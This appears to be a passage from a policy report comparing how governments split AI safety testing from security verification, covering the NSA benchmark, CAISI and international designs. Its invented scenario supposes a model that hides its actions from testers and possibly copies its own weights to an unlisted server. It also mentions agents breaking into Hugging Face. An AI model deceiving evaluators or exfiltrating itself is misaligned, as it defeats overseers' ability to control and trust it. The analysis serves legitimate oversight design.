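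Thirty days is plenty of time to run an existing test. AISI took months to build Zero Energy but only days to run it. If a new model had an ability that the NSA's benchmark did not cover, the agency would have little time to design another test. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft out of concern that it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

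The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it deceived its developer or could help someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats.

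The order also does not set up security verification. It mentions concern about the theft of American technology, but its section on frontier models does not direct anyone to check how developers guard their weights. A presidential memorandum issued three days later directs several officials, including the NSA's director, to work with companies on securing data centers and advanced AI. That work may help companies, but it is not an inspection. The NSA was therefore given the job of testing capabilities, which both security verification and safety assessment need, but not the job of checking for stolen or diverted models.

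### Rules that outsiders could not read

A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that the administration had no plans to publish it. Much of the industry did not know which models the arrangement covered or who the trusted partners were.

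The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework was unclassified but had not been published. Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark questions but is harder to justify for the thresholds, although publishing them might reveal to an adversary which abilities the NSA worries about most. Withholding the unclassified framework does not protect any test, and it prevents outsiders from seeing who is responsible for what.

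According to details leaked to Axios for its August 4 *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excluded open models. "National security risks" could include more than hacking, so the framework may be broader than the benchmark in the order. The exclusion of open models is odd, because nobody can recall an open model's weights after release, which makes testing beforehand especially important. But the exclusion may make little practical difference, since the best open models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA.

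In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). A lawsuit against federal agencies followed in early September (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). Axios reported on September 9 that people familiar with the process still did not know who would review the models (*Scoop*, 2026). The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It also lacked a public standard for reporting incidents, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

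The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Combining the two jobs is not always harmful. The IAEA also applies its own threshold for plutonium, but critics can dispute the figure because it is public. Nobody outside the NSA's program can dispute the NSA's threshold in this way.

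The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centers have secure buildings and do not depend on AI developers for money. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, the agency they would be checking.

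### What happened to CAISI

Before the order, the US government had a joint arrangement led by civilians. CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which NIST describes in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The institute chaired the taskforce, whose members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten Energy Department laboratories. They planned joint tests and risk assessments covering biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, and more than ten agencies were taking part in TRAINS by May 2026.

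That month, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with those two companies did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI's best-known public work found significant security vulnerabilities in open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

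On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

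The argument for the pause is based on security. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed public report might show attackers which model to use and where its protections are weak. This is a reasonable argument for withholding parts of a report on a new American model, at least until the developer has fixed the weaknesses. It is much weaker for DeepSeek's open models, because an attacker can download them and run the same tests. Reviewing each report before publication would have dealt with the danger without stopping every report.

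Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a June 30 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. Budd's office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI uses its reports to warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together. He asked that CAISI be allowed to continue its work and publish "to the extent possible".

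In April, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration disliked his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, The Next Web reported. In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, attributes the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

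Some work with partners still reached the public. On October 28, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models often identified a question as potentially harmful and answered it anyway. Scale published these results while keeping the test data out of models' reach, which shows that an evaluator can keep its questions secret and still share its findings. The government chose the subject, chemistry, which the NSA's cyber benchmark does not cover.

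The pause on the center's own reports lasted longer than the 60 days the order gave agencies to set up the framework. On November 8, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that politicians might alter or bury findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and prominence.

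### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department directed the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Fable 5 was the version for general use and had stronger protections. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the directive under its powers to control exports of sensitive technology; Executive Order 14409 gave it no authority to do so.

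According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. This was probably the same warning. CAISI seems to have tested the model itself only days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. But Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

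The warning was about whether a developer's protections were adequate, which is a matter for safety assessors. The government responded by restricting who could use the models, as it would to prevent diversion. That only partly addresses the problem, because if users can get around a model's refusals, an American criminal can do it as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign agent can borrow an American's account. Repairing the protections would address all of these cases.

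Still, export controls may have been the fastest legal tool available. The bureau could act within days, and a temporary suspension would limit the damage while Anthropic worked on a repair. Safety assessors at CAISI could not order even that. The case is a good example of independent action but not of independent evidence gathering, since the bureau apparently relied on a company's warning.

Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. In November, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, for general use. The Brennan Center took the episode as a sign that the government might act before its own 30-day testing period ends. That could make developers less willing to submit models voluntarily, although staying out of the program would not have protected Anthropic from another company's warning.

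An earlier political dispute makes the case harder to interpret. In February, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military and surveillance uses of Claude. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies denied that this dispute influenced the June directive, and the reported warning could also explain it. But without a published assessment of the weakness, outsiders cannot judge whether the response was proportionate.

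### One body in Britain and one office in Brussels

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported worries that a narrow focus on security might leave out ethical concerns such as bias. Chris Sestito, head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against sorting every problem into either safety or security.

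AISI has continued to study how models behave, as well as what they can do, since its name changed. One institute therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, and its staff can look for both in the same transcript. A US official with only the NSA's cyber score would have to get evidence about behavior from someone else.

AISI also has close ties to the security services. It works with the NCSC, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, as interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Yet AISI continued to publish test results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

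That comparison may reflect differences in money more than differences in organization. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. AISI is also not a security verifier, because its published work on models does not establish whether anyone has diverted them.

The European Union has combined the paperwork for safety and security, but not the testing. Developers that sign its code of practice give the European Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model, and both documents cover safety and security. The same official can therefore compare a model's reported dangers with the developer's plans for protecting its weights, and notice, for example, if a model expected to be excellent at hacking would be only weakly protected.

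The code calls for developers to publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but they can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their protections if published. The AI Office keeps the full documents, though these are developers' own accounts of their defenses and can't replace an inspection. Unlike AISI, the office works under a law that allows the Commission to demand information and impose fines.

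| Body | What it examines | Power over developers | What it releases | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, under the order | Cyber capabilities | None; participation is voluntary | Assessments to developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The benchmark and threshold |
| CAISI | Capabilities and protections, in cyber and other fields | None; testing is by agreement | Some reports until June 2026, then some work with partners | Its model reviews since June |
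| UK AISI | Capabilities, protections and behavior | None; testing is by invitation | Test results, methods and incident reports | Proprietary and security-sensitive details |
| EU AI Office | Developers' documents on safety and security | Information requests and fines | Little directly; developers publish summaries | Full frameworks and model reports |

### Proposals in Congress and abroad

Members of Congress have mostly proposed strengthening one civilian body. On June 25, a House committee advanced the AI Security and Innovation Act, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give CAISI a basis in law, authorize $20 million for it, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered placing the center in the Energy, Defense or State Department because they worry that the Commerce Department's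 main purpose, promoting economic growth, could conflict with safety. Moving it to the Defense Department might replace that conflict with another, because the military wants to use the models.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license and supervise private organizations that audit developers, instead of doing every audit itself. This would separate the examiner from the body that checks the examiner's competence, as the Federation of American Scientists wants for the NSA's tests. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow its recommendations. Because the developer would be the auditor's customer, the license would have to be valuable enough that auditors would not risk losing it to please a client.

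Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three newer proposals, none of which is law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. All three would link test results to the power to act on them, a link that was missing when the bureau restricted Fable 5.

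Under the September statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission, as Stanciuc describes it, companies would test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. Governments would agree on common standards, and UN members would consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds.

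Like the nuclear arrangement, this leaves routine testing close to the developer and has an international body check promises. But the thresholds depend on capabilities, so the international body would need test results, or a way to verify them, before it knew when to convene anyone. The statement leaves open who would provide or verify those results. The US, China and the UK, which have the most advanced developers, did not sign it.

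### How much did the division cause?

The US record looks bad for separation, but the division of work explains only part of it. The clearest effect was on which risks the new testing program covered. When the administration gave the program to agencies that specialize in cybersecurity, it got a cyber benchmark. Biology, chemistry and model behavior stayed with CAISI, which had less money, no permanent leader and no legal authority. A specialist agency tends to look at the risks it knows best, so a government that relies on one has to assign the other risks to an equally capable body.

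Dividing the work also contributed to the halt in publication. Once agencies were building a classified program to measure cyber capabilities, a public CAISI report on the same capabilities could reveal what the program was meant to keep secret. But AISI works closely with British security agencies and still publishes, so such ties do not inevitably prevent publication. US officials chose a general pause instead of reviewing each report, and kept it in place for months after completing the framework.

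CAISI's lack of influence has a different cause. Nobody in the government had a legal duty to consider its tests. The bureau that restricted Fable 5 belongs to the same department as CAISI, but that did not ensure that the decision-makers used the tests. A rule requiring officials to obtain CAISI's assessment before restricting a model, except in emergencies, would help even if testing and enforcement stayed separate. Combining the two without such a rule might change little.

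Staff shortages would have weakened any arrangement. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, though Transformer counts an additional loan. CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the classified benchmark, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration. When experts are scarce, creating a second testing program can leave both programs short of staff. Two teams could still be worthwhile if they tested the same models independently and compared results, because each might catch the other's errors.

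AISI and the divided American system both rely on voluntary participation, which is a weakness. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Only a legal duty to take part would close the gap left by developers who decline, whichever body did the testing.

The NSA may be testing models very well. Its staff probably understand network attacks better than almost any other evaluators, and because their work is classified, they can use knowledge that civilians cannot see. But the public cannot compare the NSA's results with AISI's, even for a model both have tested.

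## Four ways to divide the work, applied to one case

No government has publicly had to deal with a leaked model that was both dangerous and deceptive, so an invented case can serve as the example.

Suppose that Countries A, B and C have joined an agreement on AI. A and B are rivals with leading developers, and C is a smaller country whose companies rent out computers. The agreement limits each training run to 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model can take over a hardened test network without human help, its developer must also keep the weights on listed machines. Then four things happen:

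1. A developer in Country A finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computation. It trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the limit. Older methods would have needed eight times the limit. On the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, the run takes less than 12 days.
2. Five days after the run ends, the model crosses the cyber threshold.
3. On day 9, during alignment tests, the model hides from its testers what it has done.
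4. On day 12, the developer's security staff find a copy of the weights on a rented eight-chip server in Country C. The server is not on the developer's list, and the logs do not show whether an outsider, an employee or the model put the copy there.

The developer reports whatever the rules require and nothing more. There are four arrangements to compare:

- A chip inspectorate is an international body that checks only chips and computation. It is a deliberately narrowed version of the International AI Agency that Belfield proposes.
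- Audited national regulators assess developers at home, and an international body audits the regulators. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose this design.
- A shared evidence service collects records and test results and passes them to separate security and safety bodies. It is a construction for this comparison.
- A single body does both jobs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes close, but its purpose is to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The single body here is a milder version, also constructed for comparison.

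### The chip inspectorate

A chip inspectorate would require the least from the countries it inspected. Belfield recalls that US pharmaceutical companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared exposing their trade secrets. AI inspectors could avoid a similar fight by checking only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Countries would have a reason to accept this, because those that refused could not import the most advanced chips. Stockpiling would not help them for long, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

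In the invented case, the inspectors learn that the run used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and correctly report that Country A has complied. They learn nothing else. Nobody has to send them the test results, and they have no authority over the weights. Country B may conclude from their report that A has nothing new. Country C hears about the server only if the developer or A's government chooses to tell C.

Random audits would not help much. If the inspectors checked 10,000 chips a year out of 10 million, they would have a 0.8% chance each year of checking at least one of the server's eight chips. Even if they did, they would find the chip where its owner had registered it. The registry would identify the company that owns the server, but not the customer who rented it.

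The efficient training method is more plausible than it may seem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A tenfold gain would deliver about two years of ordinary progress at once, and an inspectorate that measured only computation could not detect it.

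Belfield's full agency would do better because it would also set standards for evaluations and information security. But Belfield expects its members to be US allies, without China. If that is right, Country B would probably not be a member, and the agreement would reassure only countries that already trusted one another.

### Does nuclear-style verification suit AI at all?

The inspectorate's failure is consistent with Afina and Lewis's argument in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They argue that nuclear inspections work because nobody can make a bomb without special materials, and even tiny traces of these can expose secret work. They consider AI difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open-source models spread, because it is general-purpose software that developers increasingly design for mass use. They add that governments built the nuclear system out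 of fear of a known and measurable danger, and that in June 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI.

Belfield replies that although a finished model may be intangible, training one requires physical equipment. Belfield also expects model evaluations to settle much of the argument over the evidence of danger.

In the invented case, inspectors can measure the training run, as Belfield says. But once someone or something copies the weights, no material is missing and there is no radioactive trace, as Afina and Lewis would expect. The evidence has also changed since 2023. AISI's 2026 tests are hard evidence that models can break into defended networks, but they do not show a threat to humanity's survival, the claim Afina and Lewis doubted most.

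Afina and Lewis would prefer a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments, alongside an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. Such a regulator would probably discover both the hacking ability and the deception. But it would have to start work during development, rather than when the developer applied to release the model, because in this case the copy appeared before any release.

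### Audited national regulators

The national regulators that Trager and colleagues describe would start that early. A developer planning a large training run would first tell its own government about the training procedure, the data and the computers. The regulator would control access to the finished model and require measures against unauthorized copying of the weights. One regulator in each country would therefore handle safety and much of security, and the main separation would be between the national and international levels.

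The international body would certify countries rather than companies. Similarly, in civil aviation, a United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short. For AI, members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also make enforcing this ban a condition of their own certification, so that enforcement became the default.

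Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, as a sign that such pressure works. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that countries will change their rules to keep access to markets, but weaker evidence that money laundering has fallen.

The design's main attraction is that it keeps training methods secret. National regulators act as a "firewall" because only they see how companies in their own countries train models. The efficient training method in the invented case comes from an example in the proposal. It warns that telling an international regulator about a tenfold efficiency gain could reveal the gain to competitors and hostile governments.

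Country A's regulator therefore learns about the method before the run begins. It receives the cyber result on day 5 and the alignment result on day 9, and learns of the copy on day 12. It can suspend the developer's license, restrict use of the model inside the company and bring in A's security agencies. It has no power over the server, so it has to ask C's regulator for help and explain why the matter is urgent. The international body finds out at its next audit unless A tells it sooner, and Country B may never find out.

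The international body also does not realize that the compute limit is out of date. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that setting such a limit well may require knowledge of the latest algorithms, but they point out a way around this. A's regulator could pass on only the model's training compute and test scores. The international body could compare these with the figures for older models and work out that training had become about ten times as efficient, without learning how. B might still benefit from the news, since knowing that a tenfold gain is possible is a good reason to look for it. A could instead recommend a lower limit without explaining why, but Trager and colleagues expect unexplained advice to be less persuasive.

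A bigger problem is that Country A's government benefits from having a strong developer and may not want to admit that the weights have leaked. The proposal quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, as saying that an elevator certificate would be less credible if the owner of the house signed it. Auditors might find A's procedures excellent and still miss an incident that A had concealed. This is less of a problem in aviation audits, because an airliner crash is hard to conceal.

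Trager and colleagues would let countries run their own checks on others, as the United States does in aviation. That would help B, but B's inspectors would cross the firewall if they looked closely at A's companies.

### A shared evidence service

A shared service would collect the evidence once, so developers would deal with one set of inspectors. The security body and the safety body would each draw their own conclusions from that evidence, and neither would need to see all of it.

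Nuclear test monitoring offers a precedent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions and can also detect earthquakes. According to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning*, 78 CTBTO stations detected the earthquake that caused the December 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Several affected countries received the data almost immediately. India, one of the worst hit, could not receive it because it had not signed the treaty.

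In March 2005, member states agreed to send live data to tsunami warning organizations on a trial basis. Some had feared for the confidentiality of the data, and others that the CTBTO would drift into disaster warning and neglect its main job. Brazil and Argentina had warned that the United States would have less reason to ratify the treaty if it could get continuous data without ratifying. The members therefore restricted the data to humanitarian purposes and to organizations recognized by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. They also specified that the work must not change the CTBTO's task. An internal paper put the cost at $250,000 a year or more, about a quarter of one percent of the organization's budget.

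The arrangement became permanent. The CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* lists 23 warning centers in 22 countries and reports that CTBTO data can arrive up to three minutes sooner than data from some other sources. Under the CTBTO's *Model Tsunami Warning Agreement* (2007), a center needs written permission to share scientific work that reveals the data in recognizable form. The agreement ends immediately if UNESCO withdraws its approval. The CTBTO supplies measurements, and each country decides whether to warn the public.

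An AI evidence service could copy most of these rules. In the invented case, both bodies would receive the compute total when the run ended and the cyber score on day 5. Either could then notice that a model trained within the limit was as capable as older models trained with ten times as much compute. The security body could check where the developer kept the weights and ask governments to lower the limit. On day 9, only the safety body would receive the alignment transcripts, and it could order the developer to stop using the model internally.

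The copy on day 12 requires a special rule. If the service sent all news about weights to the security body and all news about behavior to the safety body, both might overlook the possibility that a deceptive model had copied itself. The service should send the raw records of any unexplained event to both bodies at once. The security body would ask Country C to seal the server, while the safety body checked which accounts the model had been able to use. Country B would need to know that weights had left their listed machines, but not how the model deceives people. Ideally, B would be told after C had sealed the server, since B might otherwise try to get there first.

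The tsunami comparison is encouraging about rules, but it understates the difficulty of protecting secrets. Seismic data doesn't contain trade secrets, and no one can use it to cause a tsunami. Transcripts and training records could expose a company's secrets or help someone cause harm. The CTBTO also runs its own sensors, whereas an AI service would get much of its evidence from the companies under inspection.

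Another difference is that tsunami centers use data the network already collects. Safety assessors would want transcripts and training records that a security verifier often does not need, so the service would have to collect more evidence. Evidence would also have to flow both ways. Test-ban monitors need nothing from the tsunami centers, but a security verifier relying on a low capability score would need evidence from the safety assessors about whether the score reflects the model's full ability.

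A mistake by the service would mislead both bodies, so each body would need the right to repeat a sample of the tests itself.

### A single body

With one body, nobody has to pass the case on. The same investigators know about the deception on day 9 and the copy on day 12, so they can immediately ask whether the two are connected. They can also see that the compute limit no longer works, because they have both the compute total and the test scores.

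The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would probably have prevented the case. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and this one would be eight times the limit. Even a run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. A new method that cut computation tenfold would not be on the list. But the inspectors would have to see the method to reject it, and the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments.

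A milder single body could allow runs up to 10²⁵ FLOP and drop the list of techniques. It would require stronger protection of the weights on day 5, restrict internal use of the model on day 9, and ask to inspect the server on day 12. If it followed the draft's procedure, C would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the governing council agreed unanimously.

That council initially consists of the United States and China, which correspond to A and B in the invented case. A might want the server sealed but object to anyone from B getting near its developer's weights, and it could block the inspection. The draft also focuses on preventing training, so it is unclear whether an unlisted copy of a finished model would justify an inspection. The server has too few chips to be a cluster that its owner must declare.

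| Arrangement | Own evidence | Independent action | Contained information | Missed in the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inspectorate | Yes for computation, but it has no evidence on safety | Yes, but only on chips and computation | Very good | The new method, the cyber ability, the deception and the copy |
| Audited national regulators | Weak: one regulator judges both, and auditors depend on its records | Fast at home, slow abroad | Good between countries, weak within each | The outdated limit, and the copy if Country A keeps quiet |
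| Shared evidence service | Partial: shared records, separate judgments | Yes, if each body has its own powers | Fair: the service holds everything, each body only part | Anything the service fails to collect or measures wrongly |
| Single body | No: one set of records and judgments | No: safety and security share one decision, which a council member may block | Poor if member governments see everything | Little at first, but nobody else would catch its mistakes |

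In theory, the shared service handles this case best. It discovers almost as much as the single body and reveals less to rivals. But the comparison unfairly favors it, because its rules were easy to write once the case was known. The national regulators could start soonest, since some countries already have the necessary staff and laws.

### Too much power in one place

Critics can object that a single body would know every leading developer's secrets and could also stop their work. A spy would need to infiltrate only one organization, and a government that controlled the body could use safety as an excuse to hold back foreign companies.

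Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. But they argue that having no agreement would be worse, because between one and ten people might then control superintelligence. They would limit abuse through shared control, narrow powers and transparency. They are replying to people who want no agreement at all, and their argument does not show that one body has to do everything, since two bodies could enforce the same limits.

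The draft contains some useful protections. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and governments do not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. In an emergency, the technical body's director can change some of the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The weak point is the rule that the United States and China receive everything, so the two governments that most need watching would hold all the secrets. Each could also veto action against itself.

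A shared evidence service would have less power but would be almost as attractive to spies. It could reduce this risk by leaving most records with the developers, sealed so that nobody could alter them, and using secure enclaves to answer narrow questions. Investigators would open the full records only after an incident such as the one on day 12.

### Each assuming the other had acted

Two bodies should catch more problems than one body would, but only if both take responsibility. Suppose a single body acts on 90% of serious alerts. Two equally diligent bodies working independently would together miss only 1%. If each relaxed because the other was there, and acted on only 60%, they would together miss 16%, which is worse than the single body's 10%. Each would have to act on about 68% for the two together to match the single body. These figures are illustrative, but they show how quickly complacency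 can cancel the benefit of adding a second body.

Merging the bodies would not necessarily solve this, because departments can wait for one another as easily as agencies can. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue although they all worked for the same company.

A better remedy is to decide in advance who acts first. The body that receives an alert could be responsible for it until the other confirms in writing that it has taken over. For an unexplained copy of weights, the security body could have a standing duty to get the server sealed, and the safety body to get the model suspended, without either waiting for the other. Responsibility is clear in this way in the tsunami system, where a national warning center knows that the CTBTO will not issue the warning for it.

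The deadlines would have to be short. In disputes under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself, which is fast for diplomacy. But if each copy took about an hour and a half to send, as in the earlier example, the server in Country C could have passed the model on to 23 others by the time the acknowledgment was due.
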